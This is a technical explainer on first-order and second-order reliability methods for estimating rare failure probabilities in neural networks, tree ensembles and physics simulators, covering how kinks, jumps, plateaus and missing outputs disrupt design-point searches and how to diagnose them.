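# First-order reliability methods on learned systems with kinks, jumps and flat regions

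## What first-order reliability methods compute and assume

First-order reliability methods estimate how likely a system is to fail when failure is rare. They date from the 1970s, when civil engineers wanted failure probabilities for structures whose loads, dimensions and material strengths they knew only approximately. The same mathematics applies to any model that maps random inputs to an outcome of safe or failed, including neural networks, ensembles of decision trees, and simulators in which a trained controller drives a car. These systems can have kinks, jumps and flat stretches that a formula for a steel beam usually lacks, and such features disrupt some parts of a first-order analysis much more than others.

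### The cost of counting failures

In a simulation, a car's controller must brake for a pedestrian. Walking speed, road friction and sensor error vary randomly between runs, and the analyst wants P, the probability that the car comes within half a metre of the pedestrian. Plain Monte Carlo simulation draws N sets of inputs, runs the simulator on each, and reports the fraction of runs that fail. This estimate is unbiased, meaning that its average over many repetitions equals P, and it uses only whether each run failed.

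The trouble is that nearly all the runs are safe. Each run fails with probability P, like the toss of a heavily loaded coin, so the reported fraction has variance P(1 − P)/N. Dividing its standard deviation by P gives the relative error:

√((1 − P)/(N·P)) ≈ 1/√(N·P) for small P.

A relative error of 10% therefore takes about 100/P runs, enough for the expected number of failures, N·P, to reach about 100. Marelli, Schöbi and Sudret (2024), in *UQ[PY]LAB user manual* give the example of P = 0.001, which needs 100,000 runs. At P = 10⁻⁶ the count is 100 million, or a little over three years on a simulator that takes one second per run. Some manuals quote a figure about four times as large. Southwest Research Institute's *NESSUS Theoretical Manual* (2012) gives 396(1 − P)/P, because its 10% is a margin that should hold with 95% confidence and so must cover about two standard errors.

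### Distance in place of counting

First-order methods replace the counting with geometry, which requires a space where probability has a simple shape. The analyst rewrites the inputs as n independent standard normal variables u = (u₁, …, uₙ), each with mean zero and standard deviation one. An independent input x with distribution function F becomes u = Φ⁻¹(F(x)), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. For example, if walking speed is uniform between 0.5 and 2.5 metres per second, a speed of 2.3 lies at the 90th percentile and becomes u = 1.28. For dependent inputs, the Rosenblatt transformation conditions each variable on the ones before it, while the Nataf transformation uses only the variables' separate distributions and their correlations.

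In this standard normal space, the probability density is proportional to exp(−|u|²/2), so it depends only on the distance from the origin and falls quickly as that distance grows. However, Southwest Research Institute points out that the change of variables can bend a flat boundary between safe and failed inputs into a strongly curved one.

A limit-state function g(u) gives each run a numerical score, with g(u) ≤ 0 meaning failure. For the car, g could be the smallest gap to the pedestrian during the run, in metres, minus 0.5. The inputs that fail form the failure set, and its boundary is the failure surface. The system determines the failure set, but g is partly the analyst's choice, since g, 10g and g³ all describe the same failures. *Failure Probability Estimation and Detection of Failure Surfaces via Adaptive Sequential Decomposition* (Gerasimov and Vořechovský, 2023) shows three quite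 different functions over one failure set to illustrate that P depends only on whether each run passes or fails.

The design point u* is the failure point nearest the origin, and the reliability index β is its distance from the origin. Density falls with distance, so u* is also the failure point with the highest density and is also called the most probable failure point. Replacing g with another function that has the same failure set changes neither u* nor β, but it may greatly change the path an algorithm takes when searching for u*.

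### The half-space, where the answer is exact

Suppose the failure surface is a plane (a hyperplane, if there are more than three inputs) and the origin is safe. The failure set is then a half-space, the set of all u with a·u ≥ β, where a is the unit vector perpendicular to the plane, pointing toward it from the origin. Every failure point satisfies |u| ≥ a·u ≥ β, with equality in both places only at u = βa. So βa is the design point, and β is its distance from the origin.

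To get the probability, look at the single number a·U = a₁U₁ + … + aₙUₙ. It is a sum of independent normal variables, so it is normal itself. Its mean is zero and its variance is a₁² + … + aₙ² = 1. Hence

P = P(a·U ≥ β) = 1 − Φ(β) = Φ(−β).

This result is exact and does not depend on n, so β = 3 gives P = 0.00135 whether there are two inputs or two thousand. At β = 4, P is 0.000032. Engineers often state targets in β for this reason. In *Automating structural reliability analysis with a multi-agent large language model framework* (2026), language-model agents set up and run the analysis of a loaded column and get β = 2.66, or P = 0.0039. They compare this with the European standard EN 1990's target of β = 3.8, or P of about 0.00007.

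### FORM, SORM and sampling around the design point

The first-order reliability method, FORM, applies the half-space formula to curved surfaces. The analyst finds u*, replaces the failure set with the half-space whose boundary is tangent to the failure surface there, and reports Φ(−β). Nearly all the computation goes into finding u*. The standard search repeatedly replaces g with its linear approximation at the current point and moves to the point nearest the origin where that approximation equals zero. Each step needs a value and a gradient of g, so when the search converges quickly the whole analysis may take few runs, and the number of runs does not grow like 1/P.

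The second-order method, SORM, corrects for the bending of the surface at u*. With principal curvatures κ₁, …, κₙ₋₁, positive where the surface bends away from the origin, the commonest version is

P ≈ Φ(−β) · ∏ (1 + βκᵢ)^(−1/2).

*Annex C*, from the Joint Committee on Structural Safety (JCSS), uses a minus sign where *Reliability Methods*, the theory pages of Sandia National Laboratories' Dakota software, uses a plus sign, because the two define positive curvature in opposite directions.

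Importance sampling also estimates P from random samples, but draws them where failures are more common. The analyst samples from another density ψ and weights each failing sample by φ(u)/ψ(u), the ratio of the original density to the sampling density. The average of these weights, with safe samples counting as zero, is an unbiased estimate of P because the ψ in the denominator cancels the ψ that generated the sample. After a FORM analysis, the usual choice of ψ is a standard normal density with its centre moved from the origin to u*. The weight is then exp(β²/2 − u·u*). For a half-space, about half the samples fail, and the relative variance per sample is exp(β²)Φ(−2β)/Φ(−β)² − 1, or 3.4 at β = 3. A 10% relative error then takes about 340 runs, plus those needed to find u*, compared with 74,000 for plain Monte Carlo.

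Hasofer and Lind (1974), in *Exact and Invariant Second-Moment Code Format*, proposed a reliability measure that stays the same when the failure criterion is rewritten in any equivalent form. Rackwitz and Fiessler (1978), in *Structural reliability under combined random load sequences*, extended the search to non-normal inputs. Breitung (2015), in *40 years FORM*, still counts the resulting Hasofer–Lind–Rackwitz–Fiessler (HL–RF) algorithm among the important tools of the field. Breitung (1984) introduced the curvature correction in *Asymptotic Approximations for Multinormal Integrals*, showing that a quadratic expansion of the surface gives an asymptotic approximation to P, while a linear one can leave a large relative error.

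### The assumptions, and which method needs them

A FORM result depends on five conditions. Some concern g and matter only during the search. The rest concern the failure set, and if they don't hold, a better search cannot correct the result.

| Condition | Gradient search for u* | FORM value | SORM value | Importance sampling around u* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| g is continuous and differentiable near u* | Yes | Only a tangent plane to the surface | Second derivatives as well | No |
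| Away from the surface, gradients of g lead towards u* | Yes | No, once u* is known | No, once u* is known | No, once a centre is known |
| There is one nearest failure point | No, but it finds one at most | Yes | Yes, or a sum over all of them | Only for precision |
| The surface is almost flat near u* | No | Yes | A parabola must fit it | No |
| Most of the failure probability lies near u* | No | Yes | Yes | Only for precision |

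According to Ansys' *First Order Reliability Method (FORM)*, a gradient-based search needs a limit-state function g that is continuous and sufficiently smooth in standard normal space. On a nonsmooth function, according to Dakota's documentation, inaccurate gradients may stall the optimiser before it reaches a design point. The search also relies on g decreasing towards the most central failure point, as Gerasimov and Vořechovský point out, and even a smooth function can violate this condition. Southwest Research Institute does not guarantee that the iteration converges, even for ordinary engineering models.

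Ansys also requires the design point to be unique. How much a second one matters depends on its distance from the origin. *The Geometry of Limit State Function Graphs and Subset Simulation* (Breitung, 2017) gives an example in which a system fails if u₁ > 5 or u₂ < −4. The design point is (0, −4), which gives a failure probability of Φ(−4) = 0.0000317. The other failure region adds less than 1% to that, so missing it barely changes the estimate.

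The other example is g = β²/2 − u₁u₂, which has two design points on opposite sides of the origin, both at distance β. For β = √12, about 3.46, the exact probability is 0.000396. FORM from one of the points gives Φ(−β) = 0.000266, which underestimates it by a third. Adding the half-space at the other point gives 0.00053, which is a third too high because both branches of the surface bend away from the origin. SORM summed over the two points gives √2·Φ(−β) = 0.000376, which is within about 5%. This g is smooth, but its gradient is zero at the origin, where the search normally starts.

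When there are many inputs, a typical failure can lie far from u*. If the failure region is a half-space with β = 3, failures lie on average just 0.28 beyond the plane, but parallel to the plane they spread as widely as the inputs do. With 100 inputs, a typical failure is about 10 units from u*, while u* is only 3 units from the origin. For FORM to be accurate, the failure boundary therefore has to be almost flat across a width of a couple of units in every direction parallel to the plane. The effects of small curvatures also add up. By the SORM formula, 99 curvatures of only 0.01 each reduce the probability at β = 3 to less than a quarter of the FORM value.

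The FORM output would not reveal this. Ansys notes that the method provides no measure of its own accuracy. JCSS has found FORM and SORM adequate for a wide range of problems, but it also criticizes the lack of error estimates. It recommends checking the results with simulation, especially where an analyst suspects several design points. It also recommends asking whether u* makes physical sense, which requires no extra computation.

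Importance sampling avoids most of these conditions because it uses the design point only to centre the sampling density. The estimate stays unbiased even if the surface is curved or kinked, since the density is positive everywhere. Marelli and colleagues add that the search for the design point need not converge exactly, as a rough centre already improves greatly on plain Monte Carlo. The estimate can still mislead if a large part of the failure set lies far from the centre. Samples rarely reach that part and carry very large weights when they do, so most batches give estimates that are too low but look precise.

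FORM can work on learned models if their response is smooth or if a smooth approximation stands in for it. *Label-free physics-informed strength reduction and a neural operator* (2026) fitted three surrogates (fast stand-in models) to a neural-network model of a soil slope and ran FORM on each, taking g as the logarithm of the slope's factor of safety. The reliability indices were 1.23, 1.24 and 1.13, and the corresponding failure probabilities, 0.109, 0.107 and 0.130, all fell inside the Monte Carlo interval. This agreement is encouraging, but the test was not demanding, because failures that occur in about one run in nine are easy to count by direct simulation.

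Gerasimov and Vořechovský warn that most approximation methods "break down completely" when the output jumps, when it is only binary, or when the model returns no answer for some inputs. For the simulated car, suppose each run is scored +1 if it is safe and −1 if it fails, instead of by the gap in metres. P, u* and β do not change, but the gradient is now zero everywhere except on the failure surface, where it does not exist. A search that starts from a safe run therefore has no direction to follow.

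## Checking which irregularity a system has

Pass-or-fail scoring is one of several ways learned systems and simulators can make g irregular, and the remedy depends on the type of irregularity. Each formula below has one standard normal input u and the same failure region, u ≥ 3, so β = 3 and P = Φ(−3) = 0.00135 in every row.

| Irregularity | Example | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Kink | g(u) = max(3 − u, 4 − 2u) | The slope changes from −2 to −1 at u = 1 |
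| Jump | g(u) = 4 − u for u < 3, and 2 − u for u ≥ 3 | g drops from 1 to −1 at u = 3 |
| Plateau | g(u) = min(1, 3 − u) | g equals 1, with zero slope, for all u < 2 |
| Missing output | g(u) = √(3 − u) | g has no value for u > 3 |

The kink is mild because g falls towards the failures on both sides of it. On the plateau, about 98% of random runs score exactly 1, and none of them indicates which direction to search. In the jump example, no input has g = 0, so an algorithm that solves g = 0 has no solution to converge to.

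A missing output means the run crashed, timed out or returned nothing. *Reliability analysis of discrete-state performance functions via adaptive sequential sampling* (Vořechovský, 2022) gives the example of a structural solver that does not converge for some inputs. The analyst has to decide whether missing values count as failures. In the last row of the table, P is 0.00135 if they do and zero if the analyst discards them. A run that crashed because two bodies overlapped in a collision is probably a failure, but one that crashed because the computer ran out of memory is not.

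### What a different g can repair

The problems in all four examples disappear if the analyst uses g(u) = 3 − u instead. This function defines the same failures, so the problems came entirely from the original choice of function.

Any ordinary failure set has a g without jumps or plateaus. One such g is the distance from u to the failure surface, taken as positive for safe inputs and negative for failures. Moving u by a small amount changes this distance by at most that amount, so g cannot jump. Its gradient has length one wherever it exists, so g has no plateaus either. Computing this g requires knowing the failure surface, which the analyst usually doesn't know, but its existence shows that jumps and plateaus are defects of the chosen g rather than of the failure set.

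A corner in the failure surface is a property of the failure set, whichever function g describes that set. Suppose the system fails only when u₁ ≥ 2 and u₂ ≥ 2. The failure set is a quadrant with its corner at (2, 2), which is also the design point. If a smooth g had a nonzero gradient there, the implicit function theorem would make the failure surface a smooth curve near that point. So every g for this set has either no gradient or a zero gradient at (2, 2), and in both cases FORM has no tangent plane to use.

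Separate failure regions also remain separate whichever function g the analyst chooses for the same failure event. On any path from one region to another, g starts at or below zero, rises above zero and then returns to zero or below.

Defects of g interfere only with the search for u*, while defects of the failure set also affect the probability that FORM reports. Vořechovský notes that the two get mixed up in practice, because rewriting g can change the estimate even when the failure set stays the same. He calls such a change "obviously wrong".

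### Neural networks and tree ensembles

Each unit in a ReLU network computes a weighted sum z of its inputs and outputs max(0, z). Grimstad and Andersson (2019) point out in *ReLU networks as surrogate models in mixed-integer linear programs* that the resulting function is continuous and piecewise linear. This also allows an exact encoding with one binary variable per unit. Such a network has kinks but no jumps, unless a later step applies a threshold to its output.

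Two units are enough to show the pattern. Take

g(u) = 3 − max(0, u₁) − max(0, u₂).

Where both inputs are negative, both units output zero and g = 3. About a quarter of random runs fall on this plateau. Where only u₁ is positive, g = 3 − u₁, and where only u₂ is positive, g = 3 − u₂. Where both are positive, g = 3 − u₁ − u₂. The failure surface therefore has three straight parts, which meet at corners at (3, 0) and (0, 3). The design point is (1.5, 1.5), with β = 2.12. A search that starts at the origin may never leave it, because software commonly sets the derivative of max(0, z) to zero at z = 0. A different g with the same failure surface could avoid the plateau, but the surface would still have its corners.

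Serra, Tjandraatmadja and Ramalingam (2017), in *Bounding and Counting Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks*, count the linear pieces by the sets of units that are switched on together. With N units there are at most 2^N such sets. A single layer of n units cuts a d-dimensional input space with n hyperplanes, which gives at most

C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, d)

pieces, where C(n, s) is the number of ways to choose s items from n. For the example this is 1 + 2 + 1 = 4. For n₀ inputs and L layers with n₁, …, n_L units, the bound is

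Σ C(n₁, j₁) · C(n₂, j₂) · … · C(n_L, j_L),

where the sum runs over all whole numbers j₁, …, j_L with 0 ≤ j_l ≤ min(n₀, n₁ − j₁, …, n_{l−1} − j_{l−1}, n_l). One of their examples has two inputs and three layers of two units. It has 20 pieces, while the formula allows 30 and the simple count allows 2⁶ = 64.

Typical networks have far fewer linear pieces than the exponential maximum. According to *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* (2019), the number of pieces along a line segment, averaged over random weights, is proportional to the number of units times the segment's length. An analyst who plots g along a line can therefore expect many kinks in a large network, but not exponentially many.

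Small networks can also produce separate failure regions. Serra and colleagues describe a network with one input x in which a unit switches on when 4·max(0, x) + 2·max(0, 1 − x) exceeds 3, which happens when x < −0.5 or x > 0.5. If that unit signals failure and x is standard normal, the two failure regions are the same distance from the origin.

SORM does not account for corners. A network that takes u directly as its input has zero second derivatives inside each piece, so the curvature correction is exactly 1, however sharply the surface turns at the next corner.

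Decision trees compare one input at a time with a threshold and return a constant for each resulting box. Each comparison has a derivative of zero almost everywhere, according to *Random Hinge Forest for Differentiable Learning* (2018). A forest averages many trees, so its steps are smaller and more numerous but still flat.

Suppose a forest has learned g = 3 − u in steps of 0.1. A finite difference across an interval of 0.001 gives zero in 99% of places and −100 in the rest. Across an interval of 1 it gives −1, a slope that a search could use. *Jacobian Aligned Random Forests* (2025) uses wide intervals to get stable slopes from a forest, and sets the interval for each input according to that input's spread.

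The wider interval corrects the slope but doesn't change the shape of the failure set, which is a union of boxes. If the inputs are independent, it is still a union of boxes after the change to standard normal variables, because the change only stretches or squeezes each axis. A slanted boundary becomes a staircase, and the failure point nearest the origin is then usually at one of its corners.

### Controllers that choose among actions

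A controller that takes the highest-scoring action switches actions abruptly when the top two scores cross. Suppose the car travels at 10 metres per second and decides every 0.1 seconds whether to brake. Braking one decision later moves the stopping point forward by a metre. A tiny change in the pedestrian's walking speed can therefore make the smallest gap jump by up to a metre, twice the half-metre limit that defines failure.

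The change is larger when the outcome depends on a single decision. If the car brakes only when its detector's confidence exceeds 0.5, a confidence of 0.51 may lead to a comfortable stop and one of 0.49 to a collision at full speed. An analyst can't tell from the gap in metres that the threshold is near. But if braking always stops the car in time, the failure surface is the set of inputs where the confidence equals 0.5. An analyst who logs the confidence can then remove the jump by using confidence − 0.5 as g.

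### Contacts, time steps and early stops

The output of a simulator of physical contact can jump after a small change in its input. For example, a ball that barely clears a wall flies on, while one that clips the edge bounces back. Suh, Simchowitz and colleagues (2022), in *Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?*, studied how such jumps affect simulators that compute exact derivatives of their output. They added normal noise w, with standard deviation σ, to the control parameters θ and estimated the slope of the average outcome F(θ) = E[f(θ + w)] in two ways. The derivative-based estimate averages ∇f(θ + w) over the samples. The output-based estimate averages [f(θ + w) − f(θ)]·w/σ², which requires no derivatives.

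For smooth f, the derivative-based and output-based estimates are both correct on average. If f is instead a step from 0 to 1 at zero, its derivative is zero at every sampled point, so the derivative-based estimate is zero for any number of samples. Its measured variance is also zero, so it looks perfectly precise. The true slope at θ = 0 with σ = 1 is 0.40, which the output-based estimate matches on average.

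Many simulators replace such steps with steep ramps, for instance when modeling friction. If the ramp is 0.001 wide, the derivative is 1,000 on the ramp and zero elsewhere, and about one sample in 2,500 lands on the ramp. Two thirds of batches of 1,000 samples therefore contain only zero derivatives. Suh and colleagues call this "empirical bias". The estimate would be correct with enough samples, but with a batch of ordinary size it is wrong even though it looks precise.

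In the experiments, the derivative-based estimate led to faster progress when one block pushed another through a soft spring, but it did worse when the spring was 100 times stiffer. In the ball-and-wall task, the derivative-based estimate made no progress on a flat stretch. In a paddle game with 21 control parameters, it produced a controller that missed many balls, while the output-based estimate produced one that returned balls from different starting positions. A FORM search is more exposed to these problems than any of these methods because it normally uses the derivative at a single point, without averaging.

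Paulus, Geist and colleagues (2025), in *Differentiable Simulation of Hard Contacts with Soft Gradients for Learning and Control*, found that time steps cause part of the gradient error in simulated contacts. In one example, a point mass starts at height q₀, moves down at speed 1 without gravity, and bounces off a surface that reverses its velocity. At a later time T its height is T − q₀, so the slope with respect to q₀ is −1. A simulator with time step h registers the contact only at the end of some step k, so it computes a final height of q₀ + T − 2kh. While k stays the same, the slope is +1. Each time an increase in q₀ raises k by one, the final height drops by 2h, which brings the average slope back to −1. Automatic differentiation leaves out these drops, so its answer has the wrong sign however small h is.

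MuJoCo, a widely used robot simulator, treats contacts more like stiff springs. Its automatic gradients for objects thrown onto a plane fluctuated strongly at the default time step of 0.002 seconds and disagreed with finite differences. Smaller steps do help here, and a method that shortens the steps only during contact cut the gradient error by several orders of magnitude with the same amount of computation. Softening the contacts is another option, but according to *Bundled Contact Gradients* (2026), too much softness distorts how a robot's feet interact with the ground.

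In *Does "Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?" Give Better Policy Gradients?*, Onoda, Parmas and colleagues (2026) repeated the 2022 experiments and confirmed that jumps bias the derivative-based estimate. But in the stiff pushing task they found no sign of bias and attributed the difficulty to high variance. They also tested three standard robot-control tasks, making contacts 10 times stiffer than usual in one and 50 times stiffer in another. Combining the two estimates at each time step, with more weight on the less variable one, worked well without detecting jumps. So contact alone is not a reason to give up on derivatives, and the analyst has to test the particular simulator.

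Stopping a simulation early can also cause a jump. *Accelerated Policy Learning with Parallel Differentiable Simulation* (2022) lists early termination among the causes of discontinuity in training controllers, and adds that gradients can vanish or explode over long runs. An early stop can also leave a plateau. *Damage tolerance reliability analysis combining Kriging regression and support vector machine classification* (Chocat, Beaucaire and colleagues, 2019) simulates cracks in rocket-engine parts. The program computes a safety margin, g, as load cycles accumulate, and stops when the crack passes the limit of the physical model. The value of g is meaningful for parts that survive. For parts that fail, only its sign is meaningful, and the gradient is close to zero, which hinders the FORM search. Because the program also counts cycles, the failed runs could be ranked by the number of cycles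 survived minus the number required. This measure would change in whole-number steps, and using it would not change which runs fail.

### Scores that stop changing

A score can also be flat across the safe runs. Suppose failure means hitting the pedestrian at 1 metre per second or more, and g is 1 minus the impact speed. Then g equals 1 in every run without contact. Paulus and colleagues give a billiards example in which the gradient with respect to the shot is zero whenever the white ball misses the black one. For the car, the analyst can add the smallest gap between car and pedestrian to g in every run without contact. Near misses then score lower than wide misses, and the failure set does not change.

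Rounding produces plateaus in classifiers. A classifier computes a score for each class, called a logit, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. Let m be the lead of the correct class over the others combined. The standard calculation adds e^(−m) to 1. Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen (2026), in *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy*, report that rounding removes this small term once m exceeds about 16.6 in 32-bit arithmetic, or 5.5 in the 16-bit format bf16. The training loss and its gradient for the correct class then become exactly zero. The gradients for the other classes remain nonzero, so the gradient at the input may be nonzero but wrong.

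A softmax output can give a gradient of exactly zero in ordinary trained models. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) examined classifiers that decide whether a voter has filled in a bubble on a ballot. For one network, ResNet-20, all 1,000 correctly classified bubble images in the test gave a gradient of exactly zero at the first step of a search for misclassified images. A much simpler linear classifier gave no zero gradients. An analyst can avoid the softmax by defining g as the correct class's logit minus the highest other logit. This g is zero exactly where the classification changes.

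In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences against adversarial examples, which are slightly altered inputs that a model misclassifies. Seven of the defences seemed robust largely because their gradients were missing or incorrect, varied at random, or vanished or exploded in long computations. Using better substitutes for the gradients, the researchers broke six of the seven completely and one partially. Earlier searches had missed misclassified inputs that were close to the originals. In a reliability analysis, missing nearby failures in this way would make β too large and P too small.

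### Tests to run before the calculation

The analyst should first run the same input twice. If the two scores differ, the simulator has a hidden random input, and the analyst must fix it or include it in u. Otherwise noise can look like kinks or jumps. In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024), a plot of a classifier's loss was extremely spiky. Fixing the random preprocessing made it much smoother, though a clear local minimum remained.

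The next test is to plot g along random lines in standard normal space. Twenty lines with 100 points each take 2,000 runs. Some lines should pass through the origin, where the search for u* normally starts, and others through randomly drawn points. With 100 input variables, a typical draw lies about 10 units from the origin, so lines near the origin would miss the region where most draws fall. The plots show flat stretches, missing values and repeated changes between safe and failed.

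A steep slope can look like a jump. To tell them apart, the analyst evaluates g halfway between the two points, keeps the half with the larger change, and repeats. Ten halvings shrink the interval about a thousandfold. The change in g across a steep slope shrinks with the interval, but the height of a jump stays the same.

Finite differences at several intervals, such as 1, 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001, test whether the gradient is useful. For a smooth g, the estimated slopes converge to one value, which should match the automatic gradient. Across a jump, the estimated slope grows about tenfold each time the interval shrinks tenfold. At a kink, the left and right slopes converge to different values. The bouncing mass gives a slope of +1 over most very short intervals and about −1 over long ones, and the long-interval slope is the useful one.

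Very short intervals also magnify numerical noise. *Derivative-Free Optimization of Noisy Functions via Quasi-Newton Methods* (2018) explains that rounding and adaptive solvers produce noise even in a deterministic program. The analyst can estimate the size of this noise, σ_f, by evaluating g at equally spaced points and taking differences repeatedly, which removes the smooth part. With a suitable interval, the slope error is of order σ_f^(1/2) for one-sided differences and σ_f^(2/3) for central ones. If the noise is 10⁻⁶ and the derivatives of g are all around 1, these errors are roughly 10⁻³ and 10⁻⁴.

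Counting zero gradients takes less computation. The analyst draws random inputs and counts how many have a gradient of exactly zero in every component or, if the system provides no gradients, how many share the same score. If none of 300 random inputs lies on a plateau, plateaus cover less than about 1% of the probability, with 95% confidence. Failures are rarer than that, so the count is worth repeating further from the origin, for example after doubling every draw.

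Onoda and colleagues add a check that compares the spread of the scores with the spread of the gradients. It takes a batch of points around u with standard deviation σ. If V is the variance of g over the batch, v the variance of its gradient and ḡ the average gradient, a well-behaved g should satisfy

v + ε ≥ 2(1 − c)·V/σ² − 2|ḡ|²,

where ε allows for sampling error and c, which they set to 0.3, allows for departures from a quadratic. A step from 0 to 1 at the centre of the batch has V = 0.25 and zero gradients, so the left side is 0, the right side is 0.35/σ², and the check detects the jump. It would miss the bouncing mass, however. There the gradients are all +1 and V is about σ², so the right side is about −0.6 and g passes. The formula uses only the length of the average gradient and cannot detect a wrong sign, so the comparison of finite differences is still necessary.

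These tests can miss problems. Athalye and colleagues listed five warning signs of misleading gradients, such as random sampling finding failures that a gradient search misses. Others then began to treat the absence of these signs as proof that the gradients were sound. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) warn in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that the list does not cover every case. Random lines can also easily miss a small failure region.

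| Symptom | Irregularity | Defect of | Assumption it breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slopes on the left and right settle on different values | Kink | g, and also the failure set if the surface has a corner there | g is differentiable near u*; at a corner, the surface is also not almost flat |
| A change in g keeps its height as the interval shrinks | Jump | g | g is continuous near u* |
| Short and long intervals give slopes of opposite sign | Many small jumps | g | Gradients lead towards u* |
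| Many gradients are exactly zero, or many scores are tied | Plateau | g | Gradients lead towards u* |
| Some runs crash or return nothing | Missing output | g, once the analyst has decided whether these runs count as failures | g has a value wherever the search goes |
| Failures appear in several directions, with safe runs between them | Possibly separate failure regions | The failure set | There is one nearest failure point, and most of the failure probability lies near it |
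| The boundary between safe and failed runs turns sharply again and again | Many facets or a staircase | The failure set | The surface is almost flat near u* |

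## Searching for the nearest failure point when gradients mislead

The HL–RF algorithm, the usual search for the design point, moves from the current point u to

u_new = [∇g(u)·u − g(u)] ∇g(u) / ‖∇g(u)‖²,

where ‖∇g(u)‖ is the length of the gradient. To derive this, replace g near u with its linear approximation, L(v) = g(u) + ∇g(u)·(v − u). The points with L(v) = 0 form a plane with the equation ∇g(u)·v = ∇g(u)·u − g(u). The nearest point of a plane to the origin lies along the plane's perpendicular, which here has the direction of ∇g(u), so v = t∇g(u) for some number t. Putting this into the equation of the plane gives t = [∇g(u)·u − g(u)]/‖∇g(u)‖², and t∇g(u) is the update.

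For g = 3 − u, the slope is −1 everywhere, so the formula reaches the design point in one step from any start: [−u − (3 − u)]·(−1) = 3. On a curved surface, the search repeats the step until u converges. A FORM analysis usually takes 10 to 100 simulations, according to Barbato and Conte (2006) in *Finite element structural response sensitivity and reliability analyses*.

### Three searches by hand

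The earlier system, which fails only when both of its inputs reach 2, can also be scored by g = 2 − min(u₁, u₂). Its design point is the corner (2, 2), where β = 2.83. If the search starts at (0, 0.5), u₁ is the smaller input, so g = 2, the gradient is (−1, 0), and the update gives (0 − 2)·(−1, 0) = (2, 0). There u₂ is the smaller input, so g is again 2 but the gradient is (0, −1), and the next point is (0, 2). The search then returns to (2, 0) and alternates between these two points forever.

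Both points are safe and have the same g as the origin. Both are also at distance 2, so a program that stops when the distance stops changing would stop here and report Φ(−2) = 0.023. The probability that both inputs exceed 2 is Φ(−2)² = 0.00052, which is 44 times smaller.

The jump example has one input, with g = 5 − 0.5u for u < 3 and g = −1 from there on. At u = 0, g is 5 and its slope is −0.5. Neither value depends on the jump to failure at u = 3, so the first step goes past it to (0 − 5)·(−0.5)/0.25 = 10. A program that used this distance would estimate the failure probability as Φ(−10), or about 8 × 10⁻²⁴, while the true probability is Φ(−3) = 0.00135.

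The same search then runs into a plateau. At u = 10 the slope is zero, and the next update divides by zero.

Kinks cause similar trouble in ordinary engineering models. Barbato and Conte studied a steel frame whose material changes stiffness abruptly when it yields. They concluded that a gradient search typically fails to converge when the gradient jumps close to the design point, so the analyst may not find even a locally nearest failure point.

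### Taking shorter steps

The simplest repair keeps the HL–RF direction, d = u_new − u, but moves only a fraction λ of the way. Zhang and Der Kiureghian, in *Two Improved Algorithms for Reliability Analysis*, choose the fraction with a merit function,

m(u) = ½‖u‖² + c·|g(u)|,

which is low at points that are close both to the origin and to the failure surface. The search tries λ = 1, then for example ½ and ¼, and accepts the first step that lowers m by enough, a test known as the Armijo rule. They prove that d leads downhill on m as long as c is larger than ‖u‖/‖∇g(u)‖.

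On a smooth test function with four inputs, the search did not converge with full steps. The controlled search took 6 steps, with 17 evaluations of g and 7 of its gradient. If each gradient requires one extra run per input, the total is 17 + 7 × 4 = 45 runs. For a stretched plate with 20 random inputs, the controlled search took 8 evaluations and 4 gradients, or 8 + 4 × 20 = 88 runs. Later variants, such as *An improved first order reliability method based on modified Armijo rule*, also set the first step length and the rate of shrinking automatically.

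Zhang and Der Kiureghian describe their algorithm as globally convergent if g is differentiable. In optimisation, this means that wherever the search starts, it reaches a point that satisfies the local optimality conditions. That point may not be the nearest failure point.

The condition that g is differentiable also matters in practice. In the kink example, start at (0, 2) with c = 3, so that m = 2 + 6 = 8. The full step to (2, 0) leaves m at 8, so the search rejects it. The half step to (1, 1) lowers m to 1 + 3 = 4, and the search accepts it. This point lies exactly on the kink. If the software uses the gradient (−1, 0) there, the direction leads towards (2, 0), and a fraction λ of that step gives

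m = 1 + λ² + 3(1 + λ) = 4 + 3λ + λ².

Every step, however short, raises m, so the search stalls at (1, 1), a safe point halfway to the corner. Central differences would average the slopes on the two sides to (−0.5, −0.5) and send the search straight to (2, 2), but only because this example is symmetric.

Step control works better against overshooting. Haukaas (2004), in *Finite Element Reliability Methods in Earthquake Engineering Practice*, looked for the design point of a steel truss with 392 random inputs, where failure meant the top moved sideways more than 500 millimetres. At the starting point the response was still linear, so the first step went far past the failure surface. The Armijo rule rejected three trial points, and the whole search needed only seven evaluations of g and its gradient. With finite differences, each gradient would have taken 392 extra runs, so keeping the number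 of runs this low depends on software that computes gradients directly.

Overshooting does more harm when the simulator breaks down far inside the failure set. In *Strategies for finding the design point in non-linear finite element reliability analysis*, Haukaas and Der Kiureghian (2006) identify such breakdowns and gradients that jump as two serious obstacles. They address the jumps with smoother material models, and the breakdowns by modifying the search so that trial points can't go too far into the failure set.

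One simple rule is to treat a missing output as a rejected trial and halve the step. However, if the analyst counts crashed runs as failures, the edge of the crash region is part of the failure surface. The design point may then lie on that edge, with no gradient on the crashed side.

Haukaas also suggests approaching failure in stages. For the car, the analyst could first search for the nearest input that brings the gap below 3 metres, then start the next search from that point with a limit of 2 metres, and keep lowering the limit to half a metre. This shortens each search, but it doesn't help the search get across a jump.

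Long steps can also disrupt the change of variables. Beck and Ávila da S. (2016), in *Strategies for finding the design point under bounded random variables*, warn that the mapping may collapse when a search pushes an input beyond its allowed range. In double-precision arithmetic, Φ(u) rounds to exactly 1 once u exceeds about 8.3. A step to u = 10 then sets the pedestrian's walking speed to exactly its upper limit, where small changes in u no longer affect it, creating a plateau that the simulator doesn't have. Limiting the search to distances below 8 avoids the problem and loses very little, since a half-space at that distance has a probability of 6 × 10⁻¹⁶.

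In the jump example, step control gets closer to the answer without reaching it. With c = 10, the search rejects u = 10 and accepts u = 5, where m falls from 50 to 22.5. The slope there is zero, so the search stops at a point that fails but gives an estimated failure probability of only 3 × 10⁻⁷.

### Bisection along a ray

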